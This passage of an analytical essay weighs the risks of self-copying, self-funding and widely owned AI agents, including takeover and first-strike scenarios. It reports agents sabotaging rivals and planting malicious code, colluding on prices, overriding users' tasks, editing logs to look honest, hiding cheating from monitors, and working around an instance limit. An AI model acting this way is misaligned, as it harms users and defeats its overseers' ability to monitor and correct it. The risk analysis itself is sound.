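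Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that this did not show what Anthropic's headline implied. As Nolan reports, he pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the researchers told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. These are good reasons not to treat the trials as a forecast of what would happen on the open internet. The trials do show that an openly available model can carry out the whole sequence when nothing resists it. They don't show whether a model would begin without being told, although a person who wanted a worm could give the instruction.

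### Whether an agent can pay its own way

An agent that copies itself must also cover its costs. It stays running only if

earnings + gifts ≥ running costs,

where gifts include anything that an owner, a sympathiser or an unwitting victim provides. To spread, it needs enough left over to set up copies.

Suppose an agent costs $10 a day to run and earns $12, and setting up a copy costs $20. It can afford a copy every ten days. If every copy does equally well, the population doubles every ten days, growing by about 7 percent a day. But if competition cuts earnings by a tenth, to $10.80, each agent can afford a copy only every 25 days. If earnings fall by a fifth, to $9.60, the agents lose money and stop running once their savings are gone.

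*Personality Self-Replicators* describes experiments where agents tried to fund themselves through prediction markets, gig work, new cryptocurrencies and job applications. Many failed and some succeeded, though the essay cautions that results are hard to separate from hype. According to the essay, agents will probably compete well at tasks they can do, because they can work for much less than a person.

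*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which an open-source agent can reliably make a modest profit. The post gives about a 35 percent chance that something vaguely like this will happen within a few years. If the returns beat other investments after allowing for risk, people would start huge numbers of these agents, so the agents wouldn't need to copy themselves. Agents without legal or ethical limits might earn more, which would bring a wave of scams and ransomware. Governments and terrorist groups could also use self-funding agents to harass their enemies, even if the profits were tiny.

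A commenter replied that an independent agent's main competitors would be other agents, not people. Companies buy computing power, storage and electricity in bulk at lower prices, and they already have customers. Any firm could start another agent for less than it costs the independent one to stay running. The commenter thought independent agents could not survive through crime either, because cartels and hostile intelligence services would run their own agents at scale. Others expected profit margins to narrow quickly as more agents entered the market, and one doubted that agents running on the best and most expensive models could make enough money.

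The objection is convincing for ordinary legal work. Anyone can hire a company's agent to write code or answer emails, so an independent agent would have to match the lowest price any company could offer. In the numerical example, a price cut of a fifth is enough to wipe out the whole population.

Competition limits such agents less when somebody else bears their costs. An agent on a hijacked computer pays nothing for electricity or hardware, so it can survive on earnings too low to sustain an honest competitor. An owner with a political aim may keep an agent running at a loss. Another commenter pointed out that legitimate automated businesses would not use up the opportunities for fraud and ransomware. Large gangs may take most of the criminal market, as the first commenter expected, but their agents would do the same kind of damage.

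Competition could make the surviving agents worse. If agents that steal can cover their costs and honest agents cannot, a population that has to support itself will end up consisting mostly of agents that steal, even if most were honest at the start.

### Who can interrupt the spread

When an agent relies on other people's services, hosting companies can shut down its servers, model providers can refuse its requests, and payment services can freeze its money. An agent that carries its own weights doesn't need a model provider.

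| Who can act | Agent that copies only its files | Agent that carries its weights on hijacked machines |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | Can close the server | Can act only if the machine is one of its own |
| Model provider | Can refuse requests, though the agent may switch provider | Has no requests to refuse |
| Payment service | Can freeze accounts, though cryptocurrency is harder to stop | Has less effect, because the agent pays for little |
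| Owner of the machine | Is usually the hosting company | Can repair or disconnect it |

A self-copying agent has to be noticed before anyone can respond to it, and *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that a quiet one would look like any other web application that calls a language model. The essay recommends that hosts learn to detect suspicious patterns of these calls, that model providers learn to recognise requests from self-copying agents, and that payment services consider stricter identity checks. All three would also need a way to distinguish these agents from the many that work for a responsible owner.

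Acting early would help, because a population that has already spread is much harder to remove. The essay's example is Emotet, a malicious program. Police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests in 2021 to stop it, but it was spreading again within a year.

Incomplete removal can also favor agents that are harder to find. Suppose there are equal numbers of conspicuous and inconspicuous agents, and investigators find and remove nine tenths of the conspicuous ones but only half of the inconspicuous ones. Five sixths of the survivors are then inconspicuous, and their copies will probably be harder to find as well.

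The 2023 story "Agentic Mess", written by participants in the research programme AI Safety Camp, takes this idea to an extreme. In it, a small group of developers releases an agent that improves itself to raise its scores on a set of tests. They include a routine meant to stop it from running more than one instance of itself. The agent treats the resulting error as a bug and works around it, and slightly different copies turn up on servers elsewhere. Detectors remove most of the copies, but those hardest to recognise survive and multiply. Agents then fight one another for computing power, online services collapse, and a single agent ends up controlling most technical infrastructure.

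The story is a scenario and provides no evidence that these events will happen. Its writers say it is not a prediction and that some of its assumptions are far from certain. It is useful because readers can check each step separately. The early steps are plausible; in Irregular's experiment, an agent with a routine repair job replaced its own model because that solved the problem, much as the fictional agent removes a safeguard. The later steps, in which agents outmanoeuvre every company and government, have no comparable support.

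### Whether self-sustaining agents exist outside tests

A self-sustaining agent would have to get its own computing power, cover its costs and replace copies that people shut down, without help from whoever started it. Nobody appears to have documented one. A commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* predicted that the first self-copying worm based on a language model would appear in the wild by July 2027.

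The closest known case came to light in October 2026. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the security company Symantec had found an agent designed to carry out a complete cyberattack without human intervention. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes what seems to be the same agent. It searches for poorly protected language models to hijack and supports a cryptocurrency-mining operation.

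An operation like this comes close to meeting the economic condition, because it steals access to models and produces money. But an agent that steals access to a model has not copied itself, and the criminals who collect the coins may still be keeping it running. The agent would count as self-sustaining only if it spent its income on its own survival and kept running after the criminals had gone.

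The lack of known cases is only modest evidence that none exist. A large population would probably attract attention through its scams, spam or use of other people's computers. But a few agents that paid their bills and drew no complaints could run for a long time before anyone checked who owned them.

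## What can go wrong when many parties own such agents

The argument's fifth premise is that disaster becomes likely when many parties own powerful agents, even if every agent does what its owner wants. One owner might order an attack, or agents working for different owners might together cause damage that nobody intended.

### Herd's case that obedience is not enough

In a 2023 comment, Herd called a massively multipolar world dangerous without explaining why. He gave his reasons in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* in August 2024. He thought developers could probably make AI follow instructions, at least if the first AGI was built around a language model, and he wanted to know what would happen next.

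Herd begins by arguing that people who run AI projects will want AI that takes their orders, because they like power and prefer their own values to the average of everyone else's. He also thinks it is easier to make an AI follow instructions than to give it good values. He expects obedient AGI to spread to more and more owners unless somebody prevents it, and to become capable of recursive self-improvement before long. He fears that sooner or later "someone tells their AGI to hide, self-improve, and take over".

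Hiding matters to the argument because it defeats ordinary security. An AGI that builds robotic factories underground, or far from Earth, can improve itself and develop weapons where defenders of computer networks can't see it. An early start is also a large advantage when growth is exponential. If the hidden factories doubled their output every month, an owner who began six months before a rival would have 64 times the rival's capacity. The possible attacks Herd lists include drone strikes on data centres and on the people who control rival AGIs, and faked messages that set off nuclear launches.

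In the discussion under the essay, Herd said the biggest problem was that the worst owner tends to attack first. Decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction, while somebody with selfish plans for the future may have much less trouble giving the order. He thought humanity could survive a handful of superhuman AIs under a few governments, though not indefinitely. He knew of good arguments that the disaster was avoidable but still found it "frighteningly likely". (John Wentworth replied that a first attack that reliably wins would itself be a pivotal act.)

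Herd's argument assumes AI that will carry out any order. Leading companies train their models to refuse many harmful requests, and one commenter expected the public to insist on this once models could commit serious cybercrime on request. Another commenter pointed out that anyone with an open model can easily remove this training without much loss of ability. The argument is therefore stronger for open-weight models than for models that stay on a company's servers. It also depends on abilities that are still hypothetical, since no agent can yet build factories that copy themselves without human help.

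### The conditions that favour an attacker

Herd's fear is justified only if attacking works. Eli Tyre, whom Herd quotes in a footnote, stated the conditions more exactly. Tyre was asking when a pivotal act would be necessary, and concluded that it depends on whether powerful AIs can fight in some way for which the following is true:

(attack beats defence OR superior intelligence wins) AND (the means are cheap OR quiet).

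Nuclear weapons meet the first half of the condition, because a country can do little to stop a large missile attack. They fail the second half, because they require scarce material and large facilities that outsiders can detect. This has helped governments limit the number of nuclear powers to nine. A weapon of similar force that anyone could make cheaply in a basement would be nearly impossible to ban.

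Superior intelligence appears separately because it could decide a fight between sides with identical weapons. Suppose two AIs each command a fleet of drones, and one is better at tactics. If the weaker AI can compensate with a few extra drones, the many owners of ordinary AIs are fairly safe, because together they have far more hardware. If it would need a hundred times as many drones, an AI with a small lead in intelligence could beat all of them.

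Tyre thought the conditions probably hold, because a defender has to be ready for every method an attacker could choose. Suppose there are 20 possible methods, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of favouring the defender. The chance that all 20 do is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem and says it has often given attackers the advantage.

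However, winning in one area often isn't enough to win a war. German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost. Russia could choose among many ways of attacking Ukraine in 2022 but did not get the quick victory it expected. Tyre's conditions are therefore met only if a method is decisive by itself or the attacker can convert its gains into an advantage everywhere else.

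Steven Byrnes reached a similar conclusion by another route, according to Herd's essay. Byrnes worried that a misaligned AGI would attack early, before people had strengthened their networks and institutions, for example by provoking a full nuclear exchange. Herd considered this less likely than his own scenario because he expected AI to follow instructions and its first owners to avoid apocalyptic attacks. Choosing trustworthy owners would help in Herd's scenario, but not against an AGI that ignores its owner. Better alignment would stop such an AGI, though it would also make AI more dependable for the attacker Herd describes.

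### How the risk grows with the number of owners

Even if each owner is very unlikely to attack, an attack by at least one of them can be likely when there are many owners, just as installing many skills can make it likely that one is malicious. If each owner independently has a 1 percent chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 9 percent with nine owners (1 − 0.99^9) and about 63 percent with 100.

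If each owner has a 1 percent chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and only one attack in a hundred succeeds, each owner's yearly chance of carrying out a successful attack is 0.01 percent. For 1,000 owners, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10 percent.

| Owners | At least one attack in a year | At least one success in a year | At least one success in ten years |
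|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% | 63% |

These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the arithmetic shows that defence can make up for proliferation. As long as the risk is small, it is roughly the number of owners times the chance that each attacks times the chance that an attack succeeds. If there are ten times as many owners but defenders make each attack ten times less likely to succeed, the risk stays about the same.

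The calculation also assumes that owners act independently, which may be wrong. One attack could frighten other owners into striking, or could alert everyone and make the next attack harder. Agents that run on the same model may also go wrong together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 copies of a model started work on a game at once, and 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In another test, copies playing a repeated game of trust all betrayed one another at the same moment.

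Suppose a shared fault causes the agents of all 100 owners to attack together, once a century on average. The chance of an attack in a given year is then 1 percent, compared with 63 percent if each owner's agents attacked independently at that same rate. But defenders who could stop a single attack might not be able to stop a hundred at once.

The average owner will probably also change as AI spreads. The first owners might be governments and large companies, which have a lot to lose. A commenter on Herd's essay predicts that, without limits, AGI will eventually reach "teenagers and other malcontents", some of whom would attack for no good reason. The chance that any given owner attacks would then rise along with the number of owners. But later owners will tend to have older models and fewer chips, so their attacks should be less likely to succeed.

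### Whether striking first pays

Owners who would prefer peace could also attack if they thought waiting was too dangerous. Herd called the situation a "non-iterated Prisoner's Dilemma" with many players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, even though everyone would be better off if nobody attacked. "Non-iterated" means they play only once, so nobody can reward cooperation or punish betrayal later.

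Whether this description fits depends on how often attacks succeed. Take two owners, and let peace be worth 8 to each of them, a successful first strike 10, and a failed strike or being struck 0. Call the chance that a strike succeeds *s* and the chance that the other owner will strike *q*. An owner who waits can expect 8 × (1 − *q*). One who strikes, and gets in first, can expect 10 × *s*. Striking therefore pays if

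10 × *s* > 8 × (1 − *q*).

If strikes succeed 60 percent of the time, striking is worth 6. Waiting is worth 8 if the other owner is certain to wait too, but only 6 if there is a 25 percent chance that the other will strike. If strikes succeed 90 percent of the time, striking is worth 9, which is more than waiting is worth even when the other owner is certain to wait.

| Chance that a strike succeeds | Value of striking | Striking pays if the other owner's chance of striking is |
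|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | Above 50% |
| 60% | 6 | Above 25% |
| 80% | 8 | Above zero |
| 90% | 9 | Anything, even zero |

Only the 90 percent case is a prisoner's dilemma. The 60 percent case is an assurance game, in which each owner wants peace as long as the other does. The owners may still fight out of fear. If each thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other will strike, waiting is worth only 5.6, and both will attack. If inspections convince them that the chance is only 10 percent, waiting is worth 7.2, and both will keep the peace.

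The example assumes that an owner who decides to strike always strikes first. If both owners decide to strike and chance determines who goes first, the threshold in the 60 percent case rises from 25 to 40 percent. In the 90 percent case, striking is still always the better choice.

Herd's description is thus correct only if attacks are very likely to succeed, as he expects with a hidden and rapidly improving AGI. Even then, changing the payoffs could restore peace. Another reader of his essay suggested that owners agree to share the enormous wealth AGI might create. If this raised the value of peace from 8 to 9.5, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success would be worthwhile only if the other owner was more than 5 percent likely to strike. Herd's side of the discussion welcomed the idea for a few AGIs with different owners, which could then act together to prevent further proliferation.

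A large number of owners makes trust much harder. With 100 owners and a success rate of 60 percent, each must believe that the chance that any of the other 99 will strike is below 25 percent. That requires an average chance of under 0.3 percent per owner. This calculation overstates attackers' chances, because it assumes that defeating 99 rivals is no harder than defeating one.

Assurance also works only on owners who value peace. If an owner values peace at 2 instead of 8, striking is the better choice whenever its chance of success is above 20 percent, even when nobody else poses a threat. Inspections might expose such an owner's preparations, but no promise from the others would remove the motive.

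### Owners who give conflicting orders

Agents can also start fighting when no owner has told them to. Anthropic tested this by assigning three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, which ran on a machine that all three could control. Each copy was told to use a different programming language, and none started with any information about the others. The researchers ran the test 120 times for each of several Claude models, for up to four hours each time.

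Agents based on every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the fight either ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had first locked the others out.

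A truce could mean that an agent stopped following its owner's orders. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to keep whichever version of the program ran best. The agent using the language Rust privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then accepted the result and abandoned the jobs their users had given them. If every agent had insisted on its orders, as an owner might want, the fight would have continued. Peace between agents may therefore require them to be somewhat less obedient than the agents in Herd's argument.

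These agents had unusually good opportunities for sabotage, because all three had full control of the shared machine and nobody was watching. The test shows what conflicting instructions can lead to under those conditions, but not how often such fights would happen in ordinary use.

### Competition that nobody directs

One commenter on Herd's essay thought that humans were more likely to lose control peacefully, as AI gained economic influence, than through a war between owners. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had described several ways this might happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue no matter who carries out its steps. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will usually catch up, so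 the group still arrives.

His main example is the Production Web. Companies adopt software that does managers' work, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another because they make deals faster than people can. They sell goods so cheaply that courts and regulators can find no harm to consumers. By the time people realise the companies no longer serve them, everybody depends on the companies and nobody can shut them down. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

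Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. The ending stays the same because competition keeps rewarding whoever automates most. Replacing one company's AI with a safer one would not prevent this ending, since a competitor would take the same role. Critch therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as making individual systems safer.

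He applies the same reasoning to war. In his Flash War, two countries try to prevent a war by building AI systems to watch each other's weapons and announcing that they will answer any attack with total destruction. One system reports an attack that isn't happening, and everyone dies. It makes little difference whether the retaliation is automatic or a person orders it after seeing the false report.

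A fully automated company might compete just as well while serving its shareholders, who presumably want to survive. That is a good reason to expect it to avoid harm when its own shareholders bear the damage, but a weaker one when the damage is spread over everyone. Suppose each of 1,000 owners can build a factory that earns its owner 10 and does 0.02 of damage to every owner. Each owner gains by building. But if all of them build, each earns 10 and loses 20, even though every factory does what its owner wants.

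Anthropic saw a small version of this problem when agents had to share a system that could run a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Critch's longer chain of events, from automated management to human extinction, is still hypothetical. Governments could interrupt it at many points, and it shows only that making each agent obedient would not be enough to stop it.

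### Agents that share a budget or a calendar

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides more systematic evidence of unintended harm. It compared groups of users who each had a separate agent with groups served by a single agent, the coordinator. The agents were not told to harm or outdo anyone, but they drew on a limited resource. The study used 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

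In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for using a language model that was too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers needed to get fixes into a shared project before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so an agent had to move a less urgent patient and find them a new time. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could send each other messages.

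| Setting | Measure | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Software deadline | Value of accepted repairs, compared with the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and other patient rebooked | 71% | 84% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged shared meals and trips. Each scenario contained one special request, such as eating early because of a medicine. On average, the coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents.

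The causes differed between settings. With the shared budget, many agents never did anything. The proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66 percent in groups of 4 to 10 percent in groups of 16. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission, averaging between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so an agent could help the group by treating one user badly.

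The personal assistants mostly acted too soon. In at least 94 percent of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order or booking. But that agent had the message in its prompt in only 47 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the model. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed scenarios, blocking the agent from ordering until it had read its messages. Opus 5 agents then honoured the request 73 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when the researchers reran the scenarios unchanged.

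More communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could see the shared calendar and patient notes but could not send messages had a success rate of 81 percent in the runs available for comparison, against 70 percent for agents that could also send messages. Clearer instructions helped much more. When Paliskara and colleagues told agents not to offer urgent patients alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call, success rose to 95 percent, above the coordinator's 84.

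The results support the premise that agents can each serve their own owner and still leave the owners worse off as a group. They are weaker evidence of catastrophe, since the users lost only appointments and computing time. The researchers also built every scenario around a shortage, and language models judged whether agents had permission to interfere, with no check against human judgement.

The best remedies for the shared budget may be hard to apply among agents with unrelated owners. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results for Claude agents in groups of every size. In groups of four and eight, a lead instructed to rank jobs by value did better than the coordinator. But rival companies may not accept a common leader, and Paliskara and colleagues note that one may not be available when agents meet by chance.

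### Teams that overlook danger

A single owner may also run a team of agents, which can be less safe than one agent. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to either one agent or a team of agents made up of a manager and eight programmers, all based on the same Claude model. One job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

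Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, so the budget allowed for treating only 14 of the 100 test patients, even though 28 had sepsis. The agents had to decide how many deaths to risk to save money. The study used the single agent's choice as its standard for how the model would behave when it understood the whole problem.

| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught when a team did the work |
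|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point |

The second job was to build a program that recommends news articles, the most popular of which were mostly false. Teams again did worse on safety, but this time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's behaviour on its own, or in a team on another task, therefore did not reliably predict how a team would behave.

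The researchers trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they found fewer dangerous errors, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between single agents and teams. For the news program, they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

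Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety document with one agent who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this made teams about as safe as a single agent, whichever model they used.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and the agents in each team shared a goal and, in effect, an owner, so the study provides no direct evidence about rivalry. But if responsibility gets lost even inside such a team, it will probably get lost more easily among agents with different owners, because nobody has the authority to appoint a safety lead for all of them.

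In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) also argue that who can fix such failures depends on who runs the agents. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can change any of them. When several organisations share a platform, each must rely on common rules. On the open internet, agents may meet with no common authority, and there are some failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

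### Whether defenders can keep up

The main objection to Herd's scenario is that defenders will have agents too. If one owner in a thousand attacks, the other 999 can use their agents to find weaknesses, watch for hidden factories and repair damage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a related case for having many powerful AIs. Suppose each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI takes control, there is a 90 percent chance it doesn't share them. With many AIs, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to form alliances with some of the others.

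The earlier arithmetic also applies to AIs that would protect humanity. If each of 20 AIs has an independent 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. As the number of AIs grows, it becomes nearly certain that they include at least one protector and at least one attacker. The outcome then depends on whether one attacker can defeat many protectors, which brings the dispute back to Tyre's conditions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many AIs to one only if lasting conflict between them is unlikely, because such a conflict could kill human bystanders.

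Defenders may do better if they invest heavily. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in a large program, they will probably find different ones, in which case the attack will work. But if the defender has the resources to find and repair nearly all the flaws, most attacks will fail. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give this as a reason the advantage can move from attackers to defenders as both sides spend more.

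A defender with the same model as an attacker may still miss flaws that the attacker finds. When Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search 15 software projects, a cooperating group of 45 agents found 266 flaws, and agents working separately found 21. The group missed 9 of those 21, although its agents produced about four times as much text. The two searches covered partly different areas of the code, so a defender who searched everywhere might miss fewer.

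Sometimes a single invention protects nearly everyone. A commenter on *The offense-defense balance rarely changes* cites modern encryption, which most people thought impossible until the 1970s and which made online shopping possible. But *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* warns against relying on better defensive technology alone to prevent catastrophic conflict. Encryption, for example, protects messages in transit but does nothing against drones or hidden factories.

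### Whether coalitions can keep the peace

Owners could also agree to act together against any attacker. In the first-strike example, if a coalition's help reduced an attacker's chance of success from 60 to 40 percent, striking would be worthwhile only for an owner who thought the other owner was more than 50 percent likely to strike. Owners would then need much less trust to keep the peace. Herd placed some hope in such coalitions, provided that they were small and their members had similar values.

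The Mythos 5 truces are a hopeful sign, but they involved only three agents, all copies of one model. Agents can also cooperate against outsiders. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers, and by the third round those with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed the channel, the agents watched the public listings and matched one another's prices to the penny. A coalition of AI owners might similarly keep the peace among its members while harming people outside it.

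A coalition must also detect an attack in time. Herd suggested that cooperating AGIs could watch the whole world and perhaps use encryption to protect people's privacy, though he didn't know whether this was possible. Without privacy, he wrote, the result would not be "a nice outcome". A coalition able to inspect every factory and computer on Earth would also be close to a singleton, so it would avoid the dangers of a multipolar world partly by making the world less multipolar.

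### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that rivals can coexist when they are able to destroy one another. Herd acknowledged that humanity had survived a similar standoff so far, "but with only nine participants to date".

The record suggests that 1 percent a year is too high an estimate for governments like these. Since the end of the Second World War, the nine nuclear powers have had their weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years without using them in war. If each had a 1 percent chance of attacking every year, the chance of no attack in that time would be 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. With a yearly chance of 0.1 percent, it would be about 61 percent.

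Even at this lower rate, it would not be safe to have a large number of owners. If nine owners each had a 0.1 percent chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be 0.9 percent. With 1,000 owners, it would be 63 percent. The nuclear record is therefore reassuring about a world in which a few governments control the most powerful AI, but much less so about one in which thousands of people do.

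The comparison also assumes that AI owners would be as easy to deter as governments. A government with nuclear weapons knows that if it attacks, its victim can probably identify it and strike back at its cities. An owner who attacks through hijacked computers may hope to remain anonymous, and one who expects a hidden AGI to destroy every rival at once may not fear retaliation.

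## Reasons to think open and modular agents are safer

Herd was relatively optimistic despite these dangers because he thought language model agents were easier to align than other kinds of AGI. Others defend openness itself, arguing that it helps defenders find and fix faults or that it stops one company or state from ruling everyone else. If any of them is right, the spread of agents removes some dangers as well as adding others.

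### Goals in ordinary language

Developers who train an AI by reward have to turn their goal into a score, and the AI may learn to raise the score in a way that defeats the goal. Researchers call this problem reward misspecification. In one experiment, a program learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by earning points for passing flags along the course. It circled past the same flags repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

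*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) argues that language model agents largely avoid reward misspecification. An owner can tell an agent to win a race, and its language model was trained on enough writing about races to respond to the ordinary meaning of those words.

They make the same case about goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in other situations. Suppose a program is trained to fetch a coin in a game where the coin is always at the far right. It may learn only to run right, and nobody will notice until the coin is somewhere else. A language model agent can simply be told to fetch the coin.

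An agent is also easier to understand because it keeps its goal and plans in text files that a person can open, whereas nobody can read a goal directly off a neural network's weights. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that such agents act as though they have beliefs and desires, so people can predict them much as they predict one another. They thought the rise of these agents should cut estimates of the chance that humans lose control of AGI by about a factor of ten.

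Having many projects could cancel even a reduction of that size. Suppose a single opaque AI has a 20 percent chance of escaping control and a language model agent has a 2 percent chance. If 11 independent projects build such agents, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.98^11, or about 20 percent again. Agents are safer overall only if the opaque systems would have spread too, or if few projects build agents. Herd took the first view, at least partly, because he doubted that people who worried about alignment had much influence over which kind of AI the world would build.

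### Checking a plan before acting on it

Herd wanted to use the scaffold to add a second safeguard. One call to the model writes a plan. The scaffold sends that plan, along with written safety rules, to a second call that has not seen the earlier conversation, and carries out the plan only if the second call approves it. For example, an agent told to reduce storage costs might plan to delete old backups, and the second call would reject this under a rule against destroying data that the owner cannot restore. Herd also thought that starting each call afresh would make it hard for a model to maintain a hidden, scheming character from one step to the next.

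A second checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If a checker catches 90 percent of harmful plans, 100 out of 1,000 get past it. An equally effective second checker with independent faults would let through only 10 of those. But if half of the 100 plans exploit a weakness that both checkers share, at least 50 get through. Checkers based on the same model are likely to share many weaknesses. In the tests by Srinivasan and colleagues, having agents review each other's work did not reliably make teams safer.

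The owner of an open agent can also delete the checker, which may mean changing only a few lines of code. Many owners would have an innocent reason to do this, because every check costs money and takes time, and some checks block harmless plans. A commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay worried that their approach would be too slow to compete. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can impose a check on every customer, while the developer of an open agent can only recommend one. An agent that can edit its own scaffold might also remove the check.

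Even a perfect checker of this kind may not stop a malicious owner, who can write its rules. The philosopher Yum argued in 2024 that aligning AI probably makes the world less safe overall, because an aligned agent is a better tool for people who want to do harm. Kirk-Giannini replied that he shared many of Yum's concerns, but that he and Goldstein had claimed only to reduce the risk of humans losing control. Their argument therefore does not address Herd's fear about the owners of obedient agents.

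### Whether the words can be trusted

The alignment argument also depends on an agent's text meaning the same thing to the model as to a human reader. Fowler gave reasons to doubt this. Researchers had discovered "glitch tokens", odd strings that made some GPT-3 models respond unpredictably, although newer models no longer had those faults. Harmful text in the training data might also leave hidden triggers. Fowler imagined an agent that started to scheme like Machiavelli because its instructions mentioned Renaissance Italy. He spent a few hours searching for innocent-looking prompts that had such effects on a simple agent and found none.

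Ambiguous instructions can cause trouble even without a hidden trigger. Fowler repeated a story from Dan Neidle, a British tax lawyer, about an AutoGPT agent told to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes. The agent also tried to report them to the tax authority. Its plan would have been readable, but the owner had not asked it to report anyone.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic later tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what produced its answer, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the answer in the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

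Written reasoning is still useful for catching misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor caught more cheating on programming tasks when it could read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. But when they penalised a model in training for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

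These findings are compatible. A hint can change a model's answer without the model writing anything down, but a long, complicated plan is hard to carry out without notes. Written reasoning should therefore reveal the most about the elaborate plans that worry Herd, as long as nobody trains the model to make its reasoning look good. Developers could do this by accident if they reward agents for sounding trustworthy.

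Agents may also tamper with readable text, so it is much better evidence when they cannot alter it afterwards. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and METR later studied the records. According to the newsletter Platformer, the agents repeatedly tried to edit their logs to make it look as if they had found an answer honestly. Most attempts failed, and the surviving text was informative. METR found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, and none in which it did so. But METR had used other AI agents to read thousands of pages of records, and could not rule out that those agents had deceived it.

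### What openness gives defenders

One argument for openness as a defence is that more people can look for faults. Anyone can read an open agent's code, test an open-weight model without asking its developer, and publish a repair. Outsiders who study a closed model see only what the company allows, as METR found when Anthropic redacted the evidence it considered most informative. A hospital or a small software company can also run an open model on its own machines and have an agent search its private code for flaws without sending that code to anyone else.

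Defenders have already used open models for real security work. Hugging Face used one to work out what OpenAI's agents had done, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. Defenders also don't always need the best model. The security expert Bruce Schneier reports in Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that the Czech company Aisle used a smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated scaffold to reproduce Anthropic's results in finding software flaws.

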